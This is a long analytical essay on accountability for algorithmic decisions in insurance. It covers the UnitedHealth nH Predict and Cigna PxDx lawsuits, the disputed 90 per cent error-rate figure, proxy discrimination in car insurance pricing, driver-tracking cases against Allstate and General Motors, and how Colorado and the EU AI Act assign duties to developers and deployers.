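Wayne DeVeydt, UnitedHealth's finance chief, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter accepts that such statements are technically true but argues that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway", because software approves the simple requests and sends the rest to a clinician. Sutter works for Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so her clients oppose insurers in these disputes. Her argument doesn't depend on who her clients are, and UnitedHealth's description of its scheduling supports it.

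This kind of sorting is in one respect less harsh than the ranking that caused Ruth's application to fail, because a request that no clinician sees is approved by default. Sutter reports that an automated process her company runs with one national insurer has had a 92 per cent success rate on radiology requests. It gives answers within an hour, which is good for patients who would otherwise wait.

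The drawback falls on patients whose requests reach a clinician. The clinician sees only cases that the software has already doubted, so she has no ordinary cases to compare them with, and the referral itself may suggest that something is wrong. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and reversal rates separately for requests that software sent to a clinician and those it did not. Those figures would help, but the two groups differ because the software selects the doubtful cases for review. A better test would send some randomly chosen simple requests to the same clinicians, without telling them which they were, and count how many they denied.

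### Why only the contract claims survived

None of the patients had finished Medicare's appeals process, and this was one of two grounds on which UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case. The process has four levels: a patient appeals to an independent review organisation, asks it to reconsider, goes before an administrative law judge and finally reaches the Medicare Appeals Council.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from completing the Medicare appeals process before suing. They alleged that whenever a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that neared the last level of appeal, so that no case ever became eligible for court review. Tunheim had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. If they are, the appeals process gave each patient someone to complain to but allowed UnitedHealth to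 avoid defending its general practice. He also thought the harm could be irreparable, because a patient who cannot pay goes without care during the appeal, and later payment can't undo an injury or a death.

UnitedHealth had more success with its other argument. The Medicare Act overrides state law on any subject that federal Medicare standards regulate, and those standards regulate how insurers decide what to cover. To rule on five of the seven claims, Tunheim would have had to decide whether it was reasonable to deny the care or to use nH Predict in doing so. He therefore dismissed those five, including one for insurance bad faith and three under the statutes of Oregon, Minnesota and California.

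The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth's coverage documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. A court can determine whether that was true without deciding whether anyone should have received more days of care.

This is a narrow basis for accountability. UnitedHealth could win by showing that clinical staff made the decisions, even if they made many of them badly. The term "clinical staff" may also cover more people than the patients would like, since it presumably includes care coordinators. And an insurer that wanted to avoid such claims could state in its documents that it uses software. Patients would then know more about how it makes decisions, but they would no longer have the promise that this lawsuit relies on.

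### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

The two sides then argued about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025 to split discovery into stages. On 9 March 2026 she ruled on seven groups of requests in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

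| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Documents on nursing-home claims since January 2017, and all documents discussing nH Predict | Documents on types of facility where UnitedHealth does not use the program |
| Design of nH Predict | How it works, what it was for, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, and who they were | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
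| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying it to handle these claims, and on expected savings | The companies' general value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations into the use of AI on these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations | Records of all other naviHealth employees |
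| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| Who issued denials | The staff involved in the cases of 300 class members, and those who trained staff to use the program | The staff involved in every case, who number in the thousands |

The documents on pay and discipline may matter most, because they could confirm or refute the story about the 1 per cent target. If coordinators lost bonuses when stays exceeded the forecast, a policy describing it as only a guide would be weak evidence of how it was used, but the patients' theory would be much weaker if no one was ever penalised.

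Elkins denied the patients access to the source code because it has no bearing on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise. That follows from the contract claims, but it means the lawsuit may never establish whether the forecasts are accurate, or whether they are less accurate for some groups of patients. The patients have obtained more information about oversight than the applicants suing Workday, who cannot see that company's bias tests. UnitedHealth must give the patients the names of the people on the internal board that reviews the program, along with the board's documents.

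Elkins allowed documents from before nH Predict came into use so that the patients can compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after. She cited a Senate investigation of October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase suggests that nH Predict led to more denials, but UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's coordinators, physicians and procedures at the same time, and any of them could have raised the rate.

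*Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (National Law Review, 2026), by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, advises customers in disputes over other kinds of insurance to ask for similar documents. In a property claim, for example, they could ask whether software made the decision instead of the adjuster.

### Where the case stands

UnitedHealth had until 30 March to hand over the documents, then asked for another 30 days because the records covered nearly a decade, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*.

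By the summer, the argument had moved to the patients' claim that members overpaid because their premiums bought a kind of review they did not get. UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing a price that a regulator has accepted. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier. Elkins let UnitedHealth add the defence on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She has not decided whether the defence is valid.

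As of December 2026, the case is still far from trial, and the main question, whether nH Predict took the place of physicians, remains open. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set December 2027 as the earliest date for the two sides to be ready for trial. But in September Elkins gave the patients another month for their expert evidence and asked for proposals to extend the later deadlines.

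### The "90 per cent error rate"

News reports and social media posts often state that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90 per cent of claim denials are reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal.

In 10,000 denials, those rates would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody outside the company would have examined the other 9,980. If every one of them was correct, the true error rate would be 0.18 per cent, and if every one was wrong it would be 99.98 per cent. More generally, let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. Treating every reversal as an error,

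error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

With a at 0.002 and r at 0.9, the first term adds less than a fifth of a percentage point. The overall error rate therefore depends almost entirely on u, the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, which the appeals do not measure. The overall rate is about 10 per cent if u is a tenth and about 50 per cent if u is half.

The 20 patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. People are more likely to appeal if their case is strong and their doctor will support them, which would make the error rate higher among appeals than among denials in general. But patients who are confused, seriously ill or without a family may have an excellent case and never appeal, which could bias the rate the other way. I suspect the first effect is larger, but we can't infer that the other 9,980 people accepted the decision just because they didn't appeal.

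A reversal doesn't always prove that the denial was a mistake. The patient may have sent in records that the first reviewer never saw, or the insurer may give way because a hearing costs more than a few days of care. The patients allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that near the last level of appeal to keep them out of court. If so, some reversals are tactical and are only weak evidence that the denials were wrong, which complicates the patients' own case. Even when a denial was certainly wrong, the program's forecast may have been reasonable and the physician's judgement poor.

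Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are based on many more appeals. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023 insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 1,200 appeals and at least 960 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 8,800 denials. This appeal rate is 60 times the one alleged in the complaint, so the two figures may cover different kinds of denial.

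According to the newsletter, federal investigators found that when patients appealed denials of nursing-home stays, insurers eventually approved about 95 per cent of the requests, and 97 per cent of those that naviHealth had processed. So the complaint's 90 per cent is believable as a reversal rate. But the small gap between 95 and 97 per cent suggests that first denials of nursing-home care are usually overturned on appeal whoever makes them, although naviHealth's cases may account for much of the overall figure.

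An insurer that loses four appeals in five should want to know how many of its unappealed denials were also wrong. If only a tenth of those in 2023 were wrong, about 280,000 requests were wrongly denied. Independent doctors could estimate the share to within about five percentage points by re-examining a random sample of only 400 unappealed denials. The 300 cases in Elkins's order could provide part of this sample if the two sides choose them at random, but her order covers the names of the staff involved, not a medical review of whether the denials were right.

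### One second per denial

Patients in California are suing Cigna, another large insurer, over a system called PxDx. Their complaint alleges that the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna says it never uses AI to deny care. On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. In April the court had given Cigna until 23 December to oppose the request (*Minute Order*, 2026).

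The patients suing UnitedHealth say that a program took the physicians' place, whereas the plaintiffs suing Cigna accept that a doctor signed each denial. At one denial a second, a doctor would sign 3,600 in an hour. Spending four minutes on each would take 30 eight-hour days. A doctor signing that fast could not have read the files, so a patient could find out who denied the claim, but that doctor would have no reasons of her own to give.

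Cigna's best defence would be that some claims need no medical judgement. If a plan does not cover a test for a particular diagnosis, and the doctor who ordered it gave that diagnosis, a second doctor has nothing to add. That may justify letting software apply the rule, but not using a doctor's signature, which suggests to the patient that somebody considered the case. In an honest letter, Cigna would say that a computer applied a rule, quote the rule and explain how to reach a person if the diagnosis was entered wrongly.

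A court can check the time spent per case, and could estimate it roughly from UnitedHealth's own numbers. If each of its 122 medical directors spends 1,500 hours a year on reviews, they spend 183,000 hours in total. That would allow about an hour per case for 180,000 cases, but less than six minutes for 2 million. UnitedHealth has agreed to disclose how many notices it issued telling patients that their cover was ending. The calculation would also need to include the cases that naviHealth reviews for other insurers, including Humana, which is being sued over the same program.

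### What the rules can reach

A federal rule (42 CFR 422.101) already requires Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. An insurer that stopped paying for a stay only because its predicted length had passed would break this rule.

The rule is sound, but patients have trouble enforcing it. Under Tunheim's ruling, they can't use state law to argue that a coverage decision was unreasonable, because the federal rule preempts that claim. That leaves the four-level federal appeal, which most people never start. The rule also governs only the reasons for a decision, not its timing, so the coordinator in the earlier example could review one patient four times and the other once, and every decision could comply.

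California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a physician or another qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. It also bars software used in these decisions from relying solely on data about groups of patients, which is roughly what nH Predict is alleged to do. The Act would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because on Tunheim's reasoning the Medicare Act preempts state laws about how insurers make coverage decisions. The California law therefore mainly protects people with other kinds of health insurance. Requiring a physician to decide also does not ensure that she spends more than a second on the decision.

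Meanwhile the federal government is extending prior authorisation to patients who had rarely needed it. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, required fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, or roughly one for every hundred people it covers. A pilot called WISeR is testing AI-driven prior authorisation for certain services in six states. The technology companies that run the reviews earn a share of the spending they prevent. TechTarget reports that critics object to the pilot's low approval rates and to possible incentives to deny care.

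A pilot aimed at overused treatments should refuse some of them, so a low approval rate alone is not damning. The payment is harder to defend, because the company earns as much from a mistaken refusal as from a correct one unless the patient appeals, and the Medicare Advantage figures suggest that most patients won't. The government could reduce the incentive to refuse care by sending a random sample of refusals to independent doctors and deducting more for each mistaken refusal than the company earned from it.

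Patients already in a nursing home would benefit more if the insurer had to keep paying until the first appeal was over. Tunheim noted that his court had found no irreparable harm in an earlier case where benefits continued during the appeal. The change would cost insurers money and encourage some hopeless appeals, but a family like Lokken's could contest a forecast without first finding the money for the nursing home.

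## How car insurance prices are set and who must justify them

A car insurer quotes a price and rarely sends a denial letter. The driver pays the price or looks elsewhere, usually without learning which facts about her raised it. Most countries forbid driving without insurance, so a driver who needs her car has to accept some insurer's price.

### From past claims to a premium

Suppose Ruth Hallam asks for a quote. The insurer starts from a base price of £600 and multiplies it by 1.30 for her postcode, 0.90 for her recorded driving and 1.15 for her age:

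600 × 1.30 × 0.90 × 1.15 = 807

The postcode factor means the insurer expects drivers there to cost 30 per cent more than otherwise similar drivers in an average area. Its actuaries, the statisticians who estimate insurance costs, calculate all the factors together from past claims so that the postcode factor does not count again what age already explains. Because the factors multiply, Ruth's postcode surcharge also depends on her other factors. It adds £186 to the £621 she would otherwise pay, and an otherwise similar neighbour with a worse driving record would pay a larger surcharge for the same postcode.

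Expected claims are only part of a premium. The insurer adds its expenses and profit, and it may also charge more to customers who seem unlikely to leave. Suppose two drivers are each likely to cost £500 in claims, but one pays £650 as a new customer and the other pays £807 because she has renewed for five years without comparing prices. The insurer can use evidence about claims to justify a price based on risk, but not the extra £157, which reflects the second driver's willingness to pay. Since January 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has barred home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones.

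### How a postcode can stand in for ethnicity

Leaving ethnicity out of a pricing model does not always stop it from affecting prices. Imagine two districts with equally safe roads. In Northside 60 per cent of drivers belong to an ethnic minority, and in Southside 10 per cent do. Minority drivers' claims cost 20 per cent more on average, only because more of these drivers are new to driving, and the insurer does not record driving experience. A model that included ethnicity would charge minority drivers 20 per cent more and would not vary prices by district. A model that included district but not ethnicity would charge all Northside drivers about 10 per cent more than Southside drivers.

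Now the insurer deletes ethnicity and re-estimates the factors. Average claims are 12 per cent above the white drivers' level in Northside and 2 per cent above it in Southside, so the model charges Northside drivers about 10 per cent more than Southside drivers. The postcode has become a proxy, because it predicts claims only through its link with ethnicity. White drivers in Northside pay the surcharge too, and so does a minority driver with 20 years' experience.

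Recording experience would solve the problem in this example, but the insurer might never notice the problem because it deleted the information needed to compare the two groups. Insurance can also be expensive in a postcode because of local risks such as frequent car theft, and a driver who sees only the price cannot tell which explanation applies to her.

### Invented drivers in Italy

Italian insurers could price by birthplace without a proxy, because drivers give their place of birth on the insurers' forms. After complaints about surcharges for foreigners, Italy's anti-discrimination office recommended in 2012 that insurers charge Italian and non-Italian citizens the same. In 2014 the insurance regulator, IVASS, asked insurers to stop using country of birth. European law already prohibited pricing by gender.

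For *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues invented 2,160 drivers and requested quotes for them on a comparison website in July 2020. The drivers differed in gender, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, mileage and claims history. The researchers compared pairs who differed in only one respect, such as a man born in Ghana and an otherwise identical man born in Milan. They also repeated some queries to see how much prices changed when the driver's details stayed the same.

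*Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar audit, with 7,680 queries run in January 2024. The table gives the median extra price for drivers born outside Milan, first for the cheapest quote each driver received and then for the average of the five cheapest.

| Birthplace | 2020, cheapest | 2020, five cheapest | 2024, cheapest | 2024, five cheapest |
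|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | €10 | €7 | €8 | €2 |
| Naples | €27 | €53 | €29 | €113 |
| Romania | €17 | €39 | not tested | not tested |
| Ghana | €57 | €84 | not tested | not tested |
| Laos | €56 | €78 | not tested | not tested |
| Morocco | not tested | not tested | €125 | €252 |
| China | not tested | not tested | €103 | €128 |

Birthplace clearly still affected prices in 2024. But the table does not show that the penalty had grown, because the second audit used different foreign birthplaces and left out 18-year-olds and residents of Rome.

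The prices for drivers born in Laos are the hardest to defend. In extreme cases they were €1,000 higher than for otherwise identical drivers born in Milan. Only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, so hardly any insurer could have had enough claims from Laotian-born drivers to estimate a factor for them. Fabris and colleagues think the surcharge probably came from somebody's choice, perhaps an inadvertent one. One insurer had earlier told the anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace to indicate where a person had learned to drive, but it could have asked drivers where they learned. Four of the nine companies in the first audit appeared to use neither birthplace nor gender, so insurers can evidently set prices without them.

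Gender had a less obvious effect. The median difference between men and women was zero, but average prices were within €5 for only 39 per cent of matched pairs, compared with 89 per cent when the researchers repeated an identical query. Gender was therefore changing prices, sometimes in the man's favour and sometimes in the woman's. Comparing group averages, as New York's audits of hiring software do, would not have revealed this.

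Riskier drivers also received fewer quotes, although Italian law requires insurers to cover everyone. The 18-year-olds received 7.1 quotes on average and the 32-year-olds 9.8. In about a quarter of matched pairs, the company that was cheapest for the older driver did not appear for the younger one.

The researchers did not name the insurers. AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* reports that a journalist repeated their method, identified four insurers and asked them for an explanation. Two replied. Genertel denied using birthplace and said that invented data produce an unreal profile. This is a weak answer because IVASS also tests prices with invented drivers. Mps said that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and have fewer accidents. A regulator could at least check that claim against accident records. But the claim suggests that foreign-born drivers, who all live away from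 their birthplace, should get lower prices, and both audits found that they get higher ones.

Outsiders could run these audits because a quotation website lets them change one fact and immediately see the result. Derek Mobley could not test Workday's software this way. But the audits could not show who at each insurer had decided that birthplace should affect the price.

### Britain's argument over postcodes

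British insurers do not ask about ethnicity, so the argument in Britain is about where people live. In March 2022 the charity Citizens Advice reported what it called an "ethnicity penalty". *Discriminatory Pricing*, by Hann, Lynn and colleagues, reports that among more than 18,000 people who came to the charity for help with debt, people of colour reported paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. Citizens Advice also compared eight postcodes and found prices at least £280 higher where many people of colour lived. Crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density did not account for the gap.

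The Association of British Insurers replied that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium if everything else is the same, according to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*. That is a good answer to a charge of direct discrimination, but Citizens Advice had already acknowledged that everyone in an expensive postcode pays more. It complained that, if the pattern held nationally, people of colour would be 13 times as likely as white people to live in these postcodes. British equality law also prohibits indirect discrimination, its equivalent of adverse impact, unless the insurer can justify the practice.

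Insurers' better reply, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*, was that they also consider an area's past claims, its road layouts and what local garages charge. Citizens Advice had no access to claims data and called its own research exploratory.

The FCA could demand those data. Its researchers Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, using the census to estimate the ethnic mix of each policyholder's neighbourhood. They found large price differences, most of which disappeared after they accounted for the claims insurers expected, the driver's age, whether the area was urban, and details of the policy. In Luton, where 43 per cent of residents belong to ethnic minorities, the average premium was £627. The difference was almost £300 before these adjustments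 and £28 afterwards. The researchers could not identify the cause of the remaining £28, but suggested overheads or uncertainty about areas where an insurer has few customers.

This is much stronger evidence than the charity's, but it relies on the insurers' own forecasts. If those forecasts overstated the cost of drivers in minority areas, adjusting for them would make an unfair price look fair. Barakov and colleagues checked this by comparing the forecasts with what insurers had actually paid. In most areas the gap was about the same whatever the ethnic mix, which suggests that the forecasts were not much worse for minorities. But the check was rough, because 53 per cent of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero. The study also could not show why claims were higher in some areas, so it does not rule out a proxy like the one in Northside.

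Income may matter as well. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) describes a University of Bristol test that obtained over 1,000 quotes for one imaginary 40-year-old woman and changed only where she lived. Prices in more deprived areas included an extra 15 to 20 per cent.

The FCA requires insurers to monitor whether any group of customers gets worse outcomes and to take appropriate action if so. The insurers told the FCA that they hold no data on ethnicity. To monitor outcomes by ethnicity, they would have to collect that data or, as the FCA's researchers did, estimate it.

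### Whether an accurate price is a fair one

The actuarial defence of risk-based pricing is that customers should pay according to what they are likely to cost the insurer. On this view, unfair discrimination means charging different prices to people with the same expected costs. If an insurer ignores a real difference in risk, safer drivers subsidise riskier ones.

Competition makes this argument stronger. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who cost £400 each and 1,000 who cost £800 each, and it charges them all £600. A rival that can tell the two groups apart offers the first group £450. Once they leave, the original insurer is charging £600 to people who cost £800. No insurer can safely abandon an accurate factor while its competitors keep using it. The European ban on pricing by gender avoids this problem because it applies to every insurer.

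Critics answer that an accurate average can still be unfair to an individual. A careful driver in an expensive postcode pays for her neighbours' accidents and for local thefts, and she can do little about it except move. If bad roads and crime are already more common in poor districts, the higher premium adds to the disadvantage of living there. The law also requires her to buy insurance, so she can't go without it when the price is high.

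I find the actuarial defence persuasive against a demand that everyone pay the same, but it only justifies factors that an insurer has tested, so it cannot justify the Laotian surcharge. British law already requires insurers to show a difference in risk before charging young drivers more. If the same rule applied to every factor that closely tracks ethnicity, insurers could still charge more in some postcodes, but they would have to show that the risk there is higher.

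Insurers could also rely less on postcodes by measuring how people drive. Fabris and colleagues found that mileage barely affected Italian prices, although other research shows that it strongly predicts accidents. They suspect that insurers ignore mileage because drivers report it themselves and nobody can check. A tracking device would verify it and let a careful driver in Luton show that she is careful. She would have to let somebody record her driving, however, and lawsuits in the United States allege that companies recorded drivers without asking.

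### Who recorded the driving, and who answers for it

In January 2025 Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data business, Arity. According to Motor1's *Allstate Allegedly Paid Smartphone App Developers to Track You*, the state alleges that Arity paid app developers millions of dollars to build in its tracking software, which recorded each phone's location, speed and movement. The developers also supplied names, addresses and phone numbers, which let Arity match the records to people. One of the apps was GasBuddy, which helps people find cheap petrol. Hunton's *Texas AG Sues Allstate for Violations of Texas Privacy Law* puts the number of people tracked at over 45 million.

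The complaint alleges that Allstate turned the data into risk scores, used them for its own policies and sold other insurers access, and that this raised some people's premiums. Allstate says that Arity gets customers' consent openly and helps them obtain accurate prices.

An insurer can't tell from a phone's movements who is driving. According to Claims Journal's *Texas Lawsuit Alleges Allstate Illegally Collects Driver Data* (2025), the complaint alleges that Allstate began buying data from carmakers, including Toyota and Mazda, partly to make up for this. Suppose Ruth often rides with a friend who brakes hard, which raises her driving factor from 0.90 to 1.10. Her premium rises from £807 to £987, and she can't see from the quote that the insurer has mistaken her friend's driving for hers.

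She could complain to Arity, the insurer, the carmaker or the developer of the petrol app, but each controls only part of the process. The insurer knows how much the score added to her price but may not know which journeys the score was based on. The app developer knows what it told her about tracking but not how the insurer used the score.

Texas has had trouble holding even one corporate group to account. It sued six companies in the Allstate group. Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025) reports that in April 2025 a judge dismissed the parent, Allstate Corp., and Arity 875 from the case because neither had a sufficient connection to the state. Arity 875 developed the tracking technology, and in May 2026 appeal judges seemed divided over whether Texas could sue it there. The case against the remaining companies continues. In November the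 two sides were still arguing over Allstate's request to question the state under oath, and *Allstate May Depose Texas In Driving Data Dispute, Panel Says* (Patti, 2026) reports that Allstate won that dispute.

Drivers are also suing Allstate in a proposed class action in Chicago. In March 2026 the judge let them pursue 35 of their 38 claims, according to CNA's *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers*. Allstate had argued that the drivers never alleged that it captured their own data or that their premiums rose. Most drivers probably couldn't know either without access to the company's records.

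One surviving claim is that Arity breached the Fair Credit Reporting Act by reporting people's driving inaccurately, including when they were passengers. The Act, written mainly for credit records, already sets out much of a chain of accountability. If an insurer charges a driver more because of a consumer report, it must tell her and name the agency that supplied the report. She can then see her file and dispute mistakes, which the agency must normally investigate within 30 days. If Arity's data count as a consumer report, Ruth's American equivalent could use these rights to have her friend's braking removed from her record. The Act would not let her challenge how much weight the insurer gives to hard braking.

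General Motors collected data on drivers directly from their cars. Texas sued the company in August 2024. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar of recording drivers' locations and behaviour, as often as every three seconds, without properly informed consent. General Motors sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover.

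The commission's final order of January 2026 bars General Motors from giving such data to those agencies for five years. The company must also get drivers' express consent before collecting it and let them see and delete what it holds. The order holds the carmaker accountable for collecting and selling the data, but it does not change anyone's premium, so a driver who paid too much would still have to take that up with her insurer.

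### Colorado's chain inside the insurer

Colorado has made the strongest attempt to ensure that somebody at the insurer can answer such a complaint. A 2021 state law, separate from Colorado's general AI law, covers insurers' use of outside consumer data and of algorithms that rely on it. The law forbids unfair discrimination, which occurs when the data or algorithm correlates with race or another protected characteristic, the result is disproportionately bad for people with that characteristic, and the result is worse than the insurer's losses and costs reasonably justify.

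The last part accepts much of the actuarial defence. If Northside's drivers really cost 10 per cent more to insure, an insurer that charges them 10 per cent more may well comply, even though the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. If it charges them 30 per cent more, it would have to justify the rest with some other cost.

Colorado first applied a regulation under this law to life insurers, in 2023, and extended it to private car insurance and health plans in October 2025. The regulation requires an insurer's board or one of its committees to oversee how the company uses these data and models. Senior managers must answer for the strategy and report to the board. The insurer must also assign roles in writing, keep an inventory of its data sources and models, test them for unfair discrimination, supervise its suppliers and have a process for answering consumers' complaints. Each year it must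 send the state's insurance regulator a report, signed by a company officer, that identifies who is responsible for each requirement.

If an insurer bought driving scores like Arity's under these rules, one of its employees would have to approve the supplier and another would be responsible for testing the scores. The insurer could not pass its duty to the supplier. Thompson recommends appointing such people in advance.

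To test whether its prices differ by race, an insurer that holds no data on race has to estimate it. In 2023 Colorado's regulator proposed that life insurers do so from customers' names and addresses. Such estimates are often wrong about individuals but can reveal a difference between large groups. The governance regulation does not set a single test or a maximum difference in price, so insurers can largely choose a method that suits them.

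Most other states rely on the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which many states have since issued. In 2026, states began piloting the NAIC's evaluation tool, a set of standard questions for insurers.

| | Colorado's regulation | NAIC bulletin | NAIC evaluation tool |
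|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Guidance on how to comply with existing insurance law | Questions for regulators to use in an inquiry or examination |
| Responsibility inside the insurer | The board, senior managers and people assigned to each duty | Senior managers who answer to the board | Asks how the insurer governs its AI |
| Testing for discrimination | Required | Encouraged | Asks for details of high-risk systems and their data |
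| What the regulator receives | A report every year | Documents, if it asks | Answers in a common format |

Under the bulletin, insurers have to justify their programs only if a regulator asks, so an insurer with a poor program could go years without defending it. The evaluation tool should improve the questions, because an examiner without statistical training would know what to ask for and could compare several insurers' answers. Colorado requires an annual report, so an insurer there has to account for its program even if nobody suspects a problem.

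None of the three guarantees a driver a breakdown of her premium. Insurers that use a model like the one that priced Ruth's policy could easily provide one. A letter to Ruth would say that her postcode added £186, that her driving record saved her £90, and whom to contact if either detail was wrong. Insurers might object that competitors would learn their pricing factors, but competitors can already look for those factors by requesting quotes for invented drivers, as the Italian researchers did.

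### After an accident

Software also helps insurers decide what to pay on claims, for example by estimating repair costs from photographs or valuing written-off cars. The NAIC bulletin covers these uses as well as pricing. A low valuation can cost a driver more than years of surcharges. In Britain, the FCA has secured £200 million in compensation for customers whose insurers offered them less than their written-off or stolen cars were worth, though people can undervalue cars just as software can.

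Drivers can contest an insurer's valuation of their car more easily than they can contest their premium. A customer offered £4,000 for her car can look up what similar cars are selling for and send the insurer the advertisements. She has no comparable evidence of how much her postcode should affect her premium.

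## How the EU and Colorado divide duties between developers and deployers

The rules on hiring audits, drivers' accounts and insurance prices each cover one kind of decision. In 2024 the European Union and Colorado both passed AI laws that set duties for developers and deployers in many fields, and both postponed the main duties before they took effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the Omnibus, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, two months after Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one.

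### What the AI Act asks of each side

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an independent body has to assess the product before sale. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance.

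The developer, which the EU AI Act calls the "provider", has to identify and reduce risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. It must check its training data for bias, build in automatic logging, and give deployers instructions that explain the system's limits. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias and override the system's output.

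The deployer has to follow the instructions, watch how the system performs and put suitable people in charge of it. Article 26, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, requires these people to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes close to meaningful human involvement, but the article doesn't mention time. The supermarket company could argue that giving a recruiter one afternoon for 600 applications is a staffing decision, because the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A court would have to decide whether that recruiter has the necessary support.

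Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Article 26*. That may be too short to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. Derek Mobley sued in 2023 over applications he had been making since 2017, and an employer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted most of the logs by then.

### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

A company legally becomes the developer if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. For example, if the supermarket company buys a program that sorts customers' emails and adapts it to rank job applicants, it takes on all the developer's duties for that program.

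The Omnibus requires the original developer to give the supermarket company technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, and allow access for testing. Regulators can fine a developer that refuses. These duties do not apply if the developer has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. It is fair that a firm need not support a use it forbids, but this exception means that one sentence in the terms of sale can leave the supermarket company responsible for a program whose faults it has no right to learn about.

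It is less clear whether retraining a system makes a hospital its developer. Epic advised hospitals to train its sepsis model on their own patients' records. Under the Act, a hospital that did so would not normally become the developer if the original assessment had planned for local training, but it would if it went beyond that plan in a way that affected the system's compliance.

### A patient, a job applicant and a driver

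Suppose a doctor in Dublin is treating an intensive care patient for sepsis and uses a commercial program like the AI Clinician to recommend drug doses. Such software would normally need an independent assessment as a medical device, so it is high-risk under Annex I of the EU AI Act. The developer has to convince the assessor that the program is safe, and the hospital has to give its doctors the training and authority to oversee it.

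However, the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them and the right to an explanation cover only the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes emergency triage but not drug dosing. Ruth's father could therefore demand an explanation of how software placed him in the emergency department's queue, but not of how it affected his dose. For that, he would depend on national medical law and on what his doctor chose to tell him.

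The Omnibus may also reduce the developer's duties to him. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product-safety law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the overlapping requirements. It cannot use this power to reduce the hospital's duties under Article 26.

Ruth's job application falls under Annex III. The Act exempts software that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The supermarket company therefore could not claim the exemption by arguing that the ranking only set the reading order, though an employer in New York might avoid that jurisdiction's rules this way. The company must tell Ruth that it is using a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, public authorities also cannot use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database of such systems.

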